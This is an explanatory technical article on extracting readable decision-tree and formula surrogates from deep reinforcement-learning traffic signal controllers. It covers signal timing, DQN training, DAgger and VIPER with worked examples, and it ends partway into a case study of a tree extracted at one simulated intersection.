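# Readable surrogate policies for traffic signal control: decision trees extracted with VIPER and monotone regulatable policies

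## Learned signal controllers and why someone would want a readable copy

Traffic signal control means deciding which streams of traffic may enter an intersection, in what order and for how long. Most signals follow a timetable or a short list of rules. For about a decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to control signals using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions, receives a score for the outcome and adjusts itself to score higher. These networks often cut delay in simulation, but they consist of thousands of numerical weights, with no rules an engineer can check. A readable surrogate policy is a small decision tree, or a scoring formula with adjustable weights, that copies such a network's choices as closely as its simple form allows.

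### How a signal gives out green

A phase is one traffic movement that the signal can release, such as the eastbound left turn. A four-way intersection commonly has eight phases, a left turn and a through movement from each direction. Two phases conflict if their paths cross, so the controller gives green to a phase combination, a set of phases that do not conflict. In the usual numbering, phase 1 or 2 can run with phase 5 or 6, and phase 3 or 4 with phase 7 or 8, which makes eight possible pairs. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2020) follows this numbering. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) uses "phase" for the whole combination.

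Changing from one combination to another takes time. A yellow interval warns drivers, and a red clearance interval usually follows so that the last vehicles can leave before cross traffic starts. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, a 2008 handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration, gives a formula for both. On a level road it comes to

yellow = t + v / 2a  and  red clearance = (W + L) / v,

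where t is the driver's reaction time (typically 1 second), v the approach speed, a the braking rate (10 feet per second squared), W the width of the intersection and L the length of a vehicle (20 feet). At 30 miles per hour and a width of 70 feet, the yellow lasts 3.2 seconds and the clearance 2.0. Every such change therefore uses up more than five seconds, and a controller that switches too eagerly wastes much of the hour on yellow and red.

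A minimum green time also keeps the signal from turning back before drivers have reacted. FHWA gives typical minimums of 7 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour or less, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. Where pedestrians cross without a push button, the minimum must also allow them time to cross. Walking 60 feet at 3.5 feet per second takes about 17 seconds, and pedestrians need additional time to step off the kerb.

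Within these limits a fixed-time controller repeats one timetable. Engineers often compute it with Webster's method, which assumes that vehicles arrive at a steady rate. In its simplest form, with the adjustment factors that Wei and colleagues list set to 1, the cycle length is

C = N × l / (1 − V / S).

Here N is the number of phase combinations in the cycle, l is the seconds lost at each change, V is the sum of the hourly traffic in each combination's busiest lane, and S is the number of vehicles per hour that one lane can discharge on continuous green. With four combinations, 4 seconds lost at each change and S = 1,800, the cycle is 48 seconds when V = 1,200 and 96 seconds when V = 1,500, so a quarter more traffic doubles its length. The green time is split in proportion to the traffic in each combination's busiest lane. The plan works well if tomorrow's traffic resembles the counts used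 to compute it.

Actuated control responds to the vehicles it detects. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), the successor to the FHWA handbook, defines a signal as fully actuated when detectors on every approach control whether each phase occurs and how long it lasts. After the minimum green, a timer starts each time a vehicle leaves the detector, and the next vehicle resets it. If the timer reaches its limit, called the passage time, while someone is waiting on a conflicting phase, the green ends, which engineers call a gap-out. Steady traffic could hold the green indefinitely, so the controller also enforces a maximum green (for example, 40 to 60 seconds for the major road above). It can skip phases with nobody waiting.

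Actuated control follows sensible rules, so it is harder for a learned controller to beat than a fixed timetable. Ault and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning reduced delay by up to 73 percent, but that was relative to fixed-time control. Actuated control still leaves room for improvement, because a basic call registers that somebody is waiting but barely distinguishes ten vehicles from one.

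### Signal control as a learning problem

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers model the intersection as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward after every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so in practice the designer has to include everything relevant in the state.

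In Ault and colleagues' version, the state contains the current signal display and, for each lane, the number of approaching vehicles, their average speed, the number of stopped vehicles and their accumulated waiting time. It does not include pedestrian counts. The action is the phase combination that gets green for the next few seconds. The environment, rather than the controller, inserts yellow and clearance intervals when an action requires them, and no action gives green to conflicting phases. The learned controller therefore decides priority, while fixed logic handles the worst hazards. Other designs give the controller less freedom, for instance a choice between keeping the current green and moving to the next one in a set order.

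The reward is usually the negative of a queue length or a waiting time, so fewer waiting vehicles mean a higher score. Drivers care about travel time, but Wei and colleagues point out in their survey that nobody can measure a trip's travel time until the trip is over, by which point the signal has taken many further actions. Designers therefore use a weighted sum of substitutes such as queue length, speed and number of stops. According to the survey, nothing guarantees that this sum leads to the shortest travel time, small changes in the weights can produce very different results, and there is no principled method for setting them. A surrogate copies whatever the teacher learned from a badly chosen reward.

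The controller should maximise the sum of future rewards, discounted at each step by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps ahead counts for about 11 percent of its full value at γ = 0.8 and about 35 percent at γ = 0.9. Ault and colleagues used 0.8 for low and medium traffic but had to raise it to 0.9 for heavy traffic, because clearing a long queue brings rewards only after a while.

A rule that assigns an action to each state is a policy. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted future reward of taking that action once and following the policy in question afterwards. Given the Q-values of the best possible policy, control is easy: take the action with the highest one. Q-learning estimates them by trial. After each step it applies the update

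Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. Suppose that the present estimate for "keep the green" is −40, the step brings a reward of −6, and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of −30. With γ = 0.9 the new evidence points to −6 − 27 = −33. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −39.3.

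The differences between Q-values also matter for copying a policy. If two actions have values of −33 and −34, choosing the wrong one barely lowers the expected return, but if the values are −33 and −90, the state is critical because the wrong choice lowers it much more.

A table with one row per state would be far too large, since every combination of queues, speeds and waiting times is a separate state. The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs estimated Q-values.

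1. The controller takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability (5 percent at first in Ault and colleagues' experiments) it picks one at random, so that it also tries alternatives.
2. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory, which in those experiments held 100,000 such records.
3. It draws a random batch of records (32 at a time) and computes for each the target r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′). Here Q̂ is an older, frozen copy of the network.
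4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate, and from time to time refreshes the frozen copy. Without this delay the network would chase a target that moves with every adjustment, and learning could oscillate or diverge.

The network in those experiments was small by current standards, with three hidden layers of 64 units. Even so, fully connecting two of those layers takes 4,096 weights, none of which represents anything an engineer would recognise.

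Almost all of this happens in simulation, because no city would let an untrained controller run its traffic lights. Nearly all the results on readable signal policies come from SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), which moves each vehicle individually and models how it follows the car ahead and changes lanes. Researchers can base the simulated traffic on recorded data. Ault and colleagues, for example, released simulated vehicles to match vehicle counts from the Utah Department of Transportation in five-minute intervals. The driving behaviour still comes from the simulator's model, and Wei and colleagues warn that such models can significantly affect results. A delay figure from SUMO is therefore good evidence for comparing two controllers under the same conditions, but weaker evidence of how many seconds either would save on the street.

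Learned control does not seem to have got far on real streets. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalisable and Explainable Traffic Signal Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still write that poor explainability and poor generalisation severely limit the use of deep reinforcement learning in real-world environments. This is a judgement by researchers proposing a remedy, rather than a count of installed controllers. Their remedy adds a large language model to the learned controller, and they tested it on ten synthetic networks in SUMO.

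### Who needs to read the policy

Ault and colleagues put liability first among their reasons. They argue that transport agencies are responsible for drivers' safety and mobility, so agencies will probably not adopt a control function that they cannot interpret and regulate. The paper cites no survey of agencies or court case to support this, but it is plausible. After a complaint or a crash, someone at the agency has to explain why the signal acted as it did, and saying that the network gave that combination the highest value explains very little.

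Maintenance is a more everyday reason to want a readable copy, and one that is easier to document. A vehicle detector normally fails by reporting a vehicle all the time. Under actuated control, according to FHWA, the affected phase then runs to its maximum green in every cycle. A technician who sees a minute of green on an empty approach therefore has good reason to check the detector. With a neural network, the effect of the same stuck input depends on all the other inputs, so the technician would have to run the network on many traffic states to learn what that effect is.

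Retuning is another reason to want a readable copy. FHWA describes field observation by agency staff as often critical for finding local problems, which staff then correct with small changes to detector settings, the division of green time or clearance intervals. An actuated controller has a named setting for each of these, but a DQN has no comparable settings for its priorities. An engineer who finds that it neglects a short turning lane can change the reward and retrain it, with no assurance that the rest of its behaviour will stay the same. A surrogate can make direct adjustment possible again, provided that someone can edit it without upsetting its other decisions.

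European law may add a formal reason to want a readable copy. Annex III of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists as high-risk AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it does not prescribe any particular form of model. Whether a learned timing policy is a safety component is debatable. The 2024 definition covers components that fulfil a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that can only choose among non-conflicting signal combinations, and does not control the yellow and clearance intervals, cannot send two crossing streams of traffic into each other, but it could still back a queue up onto a railway crossing. A city would need legal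 advice on its own installation.

### Copying a network into a form that people can read

Distillation is the general technique for producing a readable copy. A trained network, the teacher, labels states with the actions it would take, and a simpler model, the surrogate, learns to predict those labels. This turns a hard trial-and-error problem into supervised learning, which has fast, well-understood methods. The teacher can also provide its Q-values, which estimate how much better one action is than another.

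A surrogate can either explain the network or replace it. If it only explains, the network keeps running the intersection, and an engineer who relies on the surrogate will misjudge the signal wherever the two disagree. In a replacement, the tree or formula runs the intersection itself, so the engineer can read the rules the signal follows, and any disagreement with the network shows up as a change in delay, possibly for the better. A replacement is more useful to an agency worried about liability, but it is harder to get right, because it has to handle the traffic that its own decisions create.

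*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) also distinguishes surrogates, which imitate an opaque model, from policies that are readable by design and need no such model. It counts 34 works on surrogates, half of them decision trees, and 54 on policies readable by design. It places the paper behind VIPER, a method for extracting trees, among the surrogates, and Ault and colleagues' monotone "regulatable" formula among the policies readable by design. The second placement is debatable. The formula controls the intersection from the start, but its most successful version learns by copying a Q-network that trains alongside it, which is effectively distillation.

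A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "are more than four vehicles waiting eastbound?", and each path through the questions ends in a leaf that names an action. The standard way to grow one is CART (classification and regression trees), which tries every available question, keeps the one that best separates the actions, and then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups.

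It compares questions using the Gini index, which measures how mixed a group is. The index is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action, so it is 0 when the teacher always takes the same action in a group and 0.5 when the group is an even mix of two actions.

Suppose that the main road has green and the teacher has labelled ten states, which differ in the number of vehicles waiting on the side road. It keeps the green at queues of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and switches at 5, 8, 9 and 12. With six "keep" and four "switch", the index before any split is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. CART places candidate thresholds halfway between neighbouring queue lengths and averages the index of the two groups, weighted by their size. Four of the nine candidates are:

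| Threshold (vehicles) | At or below | Above | Weighted Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 keep | 3 keep, 4 switch | 0.34 |
| 4.5 | 5 keep | 1 keep, 4 switch | 0.16 |
| 5.5 | 5 keep, 1 switch | 1 keep, 3 switch | 0.32 |
| 7 | 6 keep, 1 switch | 3 switch | 0.17 |

The threshold of 4.5 gives the best split. Its lower group is pure, and its upper group has an index of 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32, which is weighted by half. The resulting rule, "switch when five or more vehicles wait", agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten states. It disagrees at the queue of six, where the teacher kept the main road green, perhaps because a platoon was approaching on that road. If the state includes approaching vehicles, a second question in the upper group could separate this case, adding a leaf to the tree. Each further level of questions can double the number of leaves, so a tree five levels deep can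 have 32 rules and one ten levels deep can have 1,024, which is too many to read in practice.

Plain CART also counts all ten states in the example equally, which is a weakness for this purpose. The error is harmless if the one misclassified state is a quiet moment when either action would do. But if switching at that moment would stop a long platoon and leave a queue that takes several cycles to clear, the single error may add more delay than the nine correct choices prevent. The Gini index alone cannot distinguish these cases, so VIPER also uses the teacher's Q-values to select the states from which the tree learns.

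## Extracting a decision tree: how VIPER chooses and weights states

CART fits a tree to whatever labelled states it receives, so someone has to choose the states and their weights. The simplest source is runs in which the teacher controls the intersection. DAgger (dataset aggregation) adds states that arise while the surrogate is in control. VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction) also gives extra weight to states in which a wrong action would lead to much worse results.

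### Learning only from the teacher's runs

Behaviour cloning trains the tree only on the teacher's own runs. A good teacher keeps queues short, so those runs contain few long ones. Suppose the eastbound left-turn lane never holds more than six vehicles while the teacher is in control. When the tree takes over, it makes a few small errors that each keep the main road green slightly too long, and the lane fills to fifteen. The tree still outputs an action, because every state falls into some leaf, but the training data contained no queue of that length. If the action is to keep the main road green, the queue grows further.

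A tree can choose the same action as the teacher in 98 percent of the states the teacher visits and still fail in this way, because none of those states contains the long queue.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the risk. Suppose a run has T decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the surrogate picks a different action from the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits. The surrogate's total penalty can then exceed the teacher's by at most T²ε, and in some tasks the excess does grow with the square of T. With T = 100 and ε = 1 percent, the bound is 100, which is the highest total penalty possible over 100 decisions, so it guarantees nothing. The bound grows with the square of T because an error can occur at any of the T decisions and can spoil all the decisions after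 it.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves a corresponding bound for discounted rewards, 2Rε / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward of a single step. The total discounted rewards of two policies can never differ by more than 2R / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1 − γ. With the γ of 0.9 that Ault and colleagues used for heavy traffic, this requires the tree to agree with its teacher in more than 90 percent of states.

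For much of the day, a bad decision at an intersection probably does less harm than in the worst case. In light traffic, a queue that misses its green clears a cycle later. Near capacity, there is no spare green time to clear it, so one bad decision can affect many later ones.

Ross and colleagues also saw the problem in experiments on two video games. In a kart race, a linear controller learned to steer from a human driver's laps. Additional laps did not reduce how often it fell off the track, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its student often got stuck directly against one, because it had no example of how to get past from there. A tree that controls traffic signals similarly lacks examples of how to clear a queue that its teacher never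 let form.

### Letting the surrogate act and the teacher label

DAgger collects the missing examples by putting the surrogate in control during training. Applied to a signal, it works as follows.

1. The teacher controls the simulated intersection for several runs. A program records the states and the teacher's actions, and a first surrogate learns from them.
2. The surrogate takes over. In each state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have chosen, but the simulator carries out the surrogate's action.
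3. The newly labelled states join all the earlier ones, and a new surrogate learns from the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The surrogate that does best in validation runs is the result.

If the first tree lets the turning lane fill to fifteen vehicles, the second round's data include queues of fifteen, each labeled with the action the teacher would choose. The method needs a teacher that can label any state on request. This is tiresome for a human expert, but a neural network can do it in milliseconds.

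The bound improves too. Let ε now be the error rate on the surrogate's own states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher makes every later decision. Ross and colleagues show that the excess cost is at most uTε, plus a small remainder. If the teacher can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small. With u = 5, T = 100 and ε = 1 percent, the bound is 5 instead of 100. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound is no better than before. For a signal, u should be small at night and large in a peak hour when the queues barely clear.

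After 15 rounds, DAgger's controller in the kart race no longer fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also tried letting the teacher make some of the decisions in later rounds, so that a poor early surrogate would not fill the data with irrelevant states. In Super Mario Bros., where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the average distance was 3,030 when the teacher's share of decisions was halved each round and 2,980 when the surrogate made every decision after the first round. The second approach, which VIPER also uses, therefore performed almost as well.

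The best broad comparison is *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, in which Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 surrogates to existing networks. Behaviour cloning did clearly worse than DAgger on classic control tasks and simulated robots. The surrogates included linear formulas and small neural networks as well as trees, and none controlled traffic. But the explanation, that the student has to learn from states it visits itself, applies equally to a traffic signal.

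DAgger has its own drawbacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object that it adds some states that the teacher would never reach, and that these still affect the tree's structure. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, point out that early surrogates are very different from the finished tree, so they may reach different states. A small tree then uses some of its few splits on states reached only through earlier trees' mistakes. The teacher's labels may also be less reliable in such states, because a Q-network that has kept queues short for most of its training has had few recent training examples with long ones.

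### The VIPER algorithm

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extend DAgger with the teacher's Q-values. They wanted trees small enough for software to prove properties of them, and small trees are also easier to read. Their algorithm, VIPER, takes a simulator, a teacher π*, the teacher's Q-values Q*, the number of runs per round M and the number of rounds N.

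1. Start with an empty dataset D, and let the initial policy be the teacher itself.
2. In each round, run the latest policy for M simulated trajectories and label every state with the teacher's action. In the first round the latest policy is the teacher, so these are teacher states. From the second round on, they are states that the previous tree reached.
3. Add the labelled states to D.
4. Draw a training set D′ at random from D, with the probability of each state proportional to its weight w(s) = V*(s) − min Q*(s, a), where the minimum runs over all actions a.
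5. Fit a tree to D′ with CART. This tree is the latest policy for the next round.
6. After N rounds, compare all N trees in additional runs and return the best one.

V*(s) is the expected future reward if the teacher acts from state s onwards, which equals the Q-value of the teacher's action in s. The weight is therefore the Q-value of the teacher's action minus that of the worst available action. It is large in states where the worst action would greatly reduce the expected future reward, and close to zero where all actions have similar Q-values.

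Starting with the teacher avoids filling the dataset with the mistakes of an arbitrary first tree. The comparison at the end matters because a later tree can be worse than an earlier one. CART builds each tree from scratch, and a few new states can change its first split. Kohler and colleagues' implementation omits this comparison and returns the last surrogate.

Step 4 leaves CART unchanged. A state with twice the weight appears about twice as often in D′, so in expectation an ordinary tree fitted to D′ minimises the weighted error on D. Any other tree-fitting method could replace CART. Resampling adds some sampling noise, and a few critical states may appear hundreds of times in D′ without giving the tree any new information about similar situations.

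For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 runs. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports tests on other tasks with 10 runs per round, at most 300 rounds, at most 200,000 samples and 50 test runs, and notes that higher values produced similar trees. For a traffic signal with one decision every five seconds, an hour-long run contains 720 states, so 80 rounds of 10 runs would take 800 simulated hours and yield 576,000 labelled states. Researchers including Zhu, Yin and Chen (2022), cited by Chen and colleagues, have since used VIPER for traffic signals.

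A state in which all actions have the same Q-value gets a weight of zero and never enters D′. An empty intersection is a likely example. Chen and colleagues prove for their own variant of VIPER that such a state also has zero weight in all later rounds. Leaving these states out does not affect delay, but an engineer who reads the tree may find an odd rule for the empty intersection, because the tree was fitted only to other states.

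Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), train a teacher network that outputs a probability π*(s, a) for each action instead of Q-values. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues set Q(s, a) = log π*(s, a). The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the controller also earns a reward for keeping its choices random, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. The logarithm of that probability is the Q-value minus a constant that is the same for every action in the state, and the constant cancels when the weight subtracts one action's value from another's. With two actions at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is log 9, or about 2.2. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 4.6, and at 0.5 each it is 0.

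For an ordinary policy-gradient teacher, these numbers measure the network's confidence, which can differ from how much an error would worsen the outcome. The network may be almost certain of a choice that hardly matters because that state appeared thousands of times in training. Kohler and colleagues did not use the substitute and treated PPO teachers as incompatible with this weighting. A DQN teacher does not need the substitute because it outputs Q-values directly.

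### An intersection with three states

An invented example shows what the resampling does. A signal can keep the main road green or switch to a turning lane. Its dataset contains 100 visits to three kinds of state. In state A both roads are busy, and the teacher narrowly prefers to keep the green. In state B the short turning lane is about to overflow, and the teacher switches. In state C the intersection is almost empty, and the teacher keeps the green.

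| State | Visits | Q-value of teacher's action | Q-value of other action | Weight | Visits × weight | Share of D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −40 | −41 | 1 | 70 | 14.6% |
| B | 10 | −30 | −70 | 40 | 400 | 83.3% |
| C | 20 | −5 | −5.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.1% |

Suppose the tree can have only one split, which separates the quiet state C from the busy states A and B. A and B then share a leaf, so the tree must take the same action in both. On the original data, that leaf holds 70 examples labeled "keep" and 10 labeled "switch", so CART labels it "keep". The tree is wrong only in B. It agrees with the teacher in 90 percent of visits, but each of its ten errors adds 40 to the loss, for a total of 400.

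After resampling, the same leaf holds 14.6 percent of the data for "keep" and 83.3 percent for "switch", so its label becomes "switch". The tree is now wrong only in A. Agreement falls to 30 percent, but each of the 70 errors adds a loss of only 1, for a total of 70. Choosing between the two trees by agreement would favor the one with nearly six times the loss.

The comparison assumes that both trees encounter the same 100 states. But a tree that lets the turning lane overflow would encounter B more often and in worse forms, so VIPER keeps collecting states from the trees' own runs.

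### Why the summed loss equals the performance gap

Adding up Q-value differences in this way is exact, provided that the states come from the surrogate's own runs. Bastani and colleagues define the loss of a policy π in state s as

ℓ(s, π) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)),

which is zero whenever π takes the teacher's action. Their Lemma 2.1 concerns a run with a fixed number of decisions and no discounting. It states that the expected sum of these losses over a run controlled by π equals the teacher's expected total reward minus that of π, in other words the performance gap.

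The proof tracks the expected total reward if the teacher took over after the surrogate's latest action. Suppose the teacher would earn −100 from the starting state. The surrogate's first action has a Q-value of −103, so the forecast falls by 3. At the second decision the surrogate does what the teacher would do, and the forecast doesn't change. A later error lowers it by another 5. At the end of the run the total is −108, and the losses of 3 and 5 add up to the gap of 8 between the surrogate and the teacher. Random arrivals also move the forecast up and down, but these movements average out to zero.

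Li and colleagues write the same identity for discounted rewards, the usual case in signal control. Garrido-Merchán uses a related one that weights each disagreement by how often the teacher visits the state. In a grid world with 16,944 reachable states, where every value could be calculated exactly, a bound based on the reward lost at each disagreement was tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700. Most of the looseness in the worst-case bound therefore came from assuming that every disagreement loses as much reward as possible.

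VIPER minimises an upper bound on the loss ℓ. The bound is the full weight w(s) for any wrong action in state s and zero for the right one. With two actions, the bound equals ℓ because the only wrong action is also the worst one.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theoretical results apply to Q-DAgger, the general method from which Bastani and colleagues derive VIPER. Q-DAgger runs DAgger with each error multiplied by w(s). By Theorem 2.2, the surrogate's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most Tε plus a small remainder, where ε is now the average weighted training loss. DAgger's bound has the additional factor u.

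The factor has moved into ε, which now includes the severity of each mistake. Suppose again that T = 100 and the surrogate errs in 1 percent of states, and that the largest loss from a single error is 50. DAgger's bound is 50 × 100 × 0.01 = 50, wherever the errors occur. If they all occur in states with a weight of 0.5, the average weighted loss is 0.005 and Q-DAgger's bound is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. If they all occur in states with a weight of 50, Q-DAgger's bound is also 50. The improvement depends on the surrogate being accurate in critical states.

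Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of states. The run starts in the middle. With nine states on either side, it lasts at most 30 steps, and the best reward, 30, lies below the eighth state to the left. The optimal policy walks left eight times and then goes down. At the far right end of the row there is a reward of 29.5, and at the far left end there is nothing. (The paper treats a row of any length. These numbers are one case.)

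A policy that always goes left agrees with the optimal one in nine of the ten states it visits, but it earns nothing because it walks past the eighth state. A policy that always goes right disagrees in nine of its ten states and earns 29.5. Most of its disagreements lose no reward, because there would still be time to turn round and collect the 30. Only the last step to the right end loses anything, a reward of 0.5. Counting errors ranks the left policy higher, while the loss ℓ ranks the two correctly. The longer the row, the closer the left policy's agreement comes to 100 percent.

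None of these guarantees extends to the trees that VIPER produces. The proof needs a no-regret learner, whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. A convex loss, roughly one whose error surface has a single valley, lets a learner approach the best available surrogate from any starting point. A tree's questions are discrete choices, its loss is not convex, and CART picks one question at a time without reconsidering. Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic for this reason. Chen and colleagues introduce VIPER by saying that Ross and colleagues showed such a procedure is guaranteed to find a good student, which is too strong a claim for a tree.

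Even for a convex surrogate, the required number of rounds is far larger than the number used in practice. It grows with the square of T and the square of the largest loss. With T = 100 and a largest loss of 50, the product of the two squares is 25 million before constants and logarithms, compared with the 80 rounds used for Pong. Lemma 2.1 holds for any policy, including a tree, so it is still a sound reason for the choice of weights. However, a particular tree has to be run to find out how well it performs.

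### Tree sizes and rewards in the experiments

The main test was Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of the screen image. Scores run from −21 to 21, and the teacher, a deep Q-network, scored 21. Bastani and colleagues grew trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score. The last column follows from VIPER's node count, because a binary tree has one more leaf than it has questions.

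| Score in Pong | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes | VIPER, leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 | 16 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 | 64 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 | 385 |

At full reward, VIPER's tree is about a tenth the size of DAgger's. A computer can check its 385 rules, but they are too many for a person to read comfortably. Accepting a reward of 20 instead of 21 shrinks the tree to a more readable 64 rules, as the middle row shows. On cart-pole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one question and two leaves earned the maximum reward.

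Bastani and colleagues think the smaller trees are probably due to greater accuracy in critical states. The shape of a tree's rules may explain how. CART compares one variable at a time with a threshold, so a rule such as "give green to the longer queue" needs a staircase of small steps along the line where the queues are equal. Garrido-Merchán proves that the number of cells needed for slanted boundaries like this one grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^(d−1), where ε is the permitted disagreement and d is the number of variables. At 10 percent disagreement with four variables, that is on the order of 1,000 cells. Close to the boundary, however, the teacher's values for the two actions are almost equal. If these are the only two actions, the weights there are close to zero, so a weighted tree can leave the staircase coarse with little loss.

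The method also worked on half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The actions are continuous forces, so the surrogate was a regression tree, which outputs numbers. It earned a reward of 4,014, about 4 percent less than the network's 4,189, but its 9,757 nodes made it too large for a person to read.

There is less independent evidence for the weighting than for DAgger itself. Kohler and colleagues found that Q-DAgger worked best on Atari games, but they used only five repetitions per method. They could not try it on the simulated robots because the teachers' actions were continuous, and plain DAgger did best there. The size comparison in Pong is striking, but it comes from a single game with three actions.

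### Where the weights can mislead

A Q-network can control an intersection well as long as it ranks the best action first. VIPER also needs accurate value estimates, because it weights each state by the difference between the values of the best and worst actions. The estimate for the worst action is likely to be the least reliable, since a trained controller seldom takes that action and has few recent records of what follows. Suppose the network estimates the value of the wrong action in state B at −35 instead of −70. The weight drops from 40 to 5, and visits times weight becomes 50 for B against 70 for A. The shared leaf goes back to "keep", and the tree repeats the serious error. The teacher would still act correctly in B, so its performance would not reveal the problem.

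Discounting can distort the weights in a similar way, especially at a low γ such as 0.8. If a wrong action fills a turning lane that takes several cycles to clear, much of the harm comes too late to affect the Q-values much, so the state looks less critical than it is.

When there are more than two actions, VIPER weights each state as if a mistaken tree would choose the worst one. Suppose state A has a third action, green for an approach with no traffic, whose Q-value is −80. A's weight rises from 1 to 40, the same as B's, even though the tree is unlikely to choose that action. The shared leaf now has a total weight of 2,800 for "keep" and 400 for "switch", so the tree is again wrong in B. A signal with eight phase combinations will nearly always have a useless one available, so the weight may mostly reflect how much traffic is waiting and depend little on whether the choice between the sensible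 actions matters.

The row of states has the same defect. Going down is possible in only one of them, and trying it anywhere else ends the run with no reward. The worst action therefore lowers the return by 30 in every state where the choice matters, so w(s) is the same in all of them. Weighted by w(s), the left policy has one error and the right policy has nine, so the weighting favours the left policy, which earns nothing. The example supports the exact loss ℓ but not the simplified weight that VIPER uses.

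Li and colleagues propose a remedy that counts the loss from each action separately. To label a leaf, their method adds up the loss that each possible label would cause over the states in that leaf. In the example with the third action, the loss would be 400 for "keep", 70 for "switch" and at least 2,800 for green for the empty approach, so the method correctly chooses "switch". They report that a tree has to be larger to fit the same data when it uses these losses alone, so for small trees they add a penalty for each disagreement with the teacher. Their method still depends on the Q-values being about right.

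Even with better weights, VIPER's trees would fall short of the best possible ones. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, which is one motive for training trees directly. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for doing so, describes an "imitation gap", meaning that the best policy that fits into a small tree may behave quite differently from the network. For example, a network can hold a green for exactly as long as an approaching platoon needs, but a tree with eight leaves may do better with a simple rule about queue lengths that the network never follows. VIPER could find such a rule only by accident, because every label in its data comes from the network. VIPER also handles only one controller at a time, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends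 it to several that act together.

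## A worked extraction: a tree from a deep Q-network at one intersection

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Decision Tree from Trained Deep Reinforcement Learning in Traffic Signal Control*, extracted decision trees from a deep Q-network for one simulated intersection. Their conference paper prints one tree with the number of recorded states in every leaf, so a reader can work out what it would do to traffic. The paper reports rewards for trees up to nine levels deep, and its size comparison uses a five-level tree, but the printed tree has three levels. The paper does not show that any one of these trees both performs well and is easy to read.

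### The intersection and its teacher

The intersection joins a north–south road with a speed limit of 20 metres per second and an east–west road with a limit of 11. Each SUMO simulation lasts 5,400 seconds, during which 1,000 cars appear at random. Traffic is light, at 667 cars an hour across all approaches, since a single lane can discharge about 1,800 an hour on continuous green.

The state is a list of cells covering the roads within 150 metres of the intersection. Each cell is 1 if it contains a vehicle and 0 if it is empty. The paper's description of the state does not mention speeds, waiting times or the current signal display. Every five seconds the controller chooses one of four phase combinations (the paper calls them phases): north–south straight, north–south left turn, east–west straight, and east–west left turn.

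When the choice changes, the simulator inserts two seconds of yellow. FHWA's formula gives 4.3 seconds for the faster road and 2.8 for the slower one, before any red clearance. Switching therefore takes less time in this simulation than it would on a street, which favours a controller that switches often.

The reward is the negative of the queue lengths plus a multiple of the time that the first vehicle in each lane has waited. The paper does not report the multiplier. Waiting time affects the reward but is missing from the state, so a driver who has just stopped and one who has waited five minutes in the same cell produce the same input.

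The teacher has two hidden layers, of 24 and 48 units, and a discount factor of 0.75. With decisions five seconds apart, a reward one minute ahead counts for about 3 percent of its full value. The teacher's total reward had levelled off by about episode 200, when Zhu and colleagues saved the network. They let it control 20 runs, recorded its choices, and used 80 percent of the data to fit trees and 20 percent to test them.

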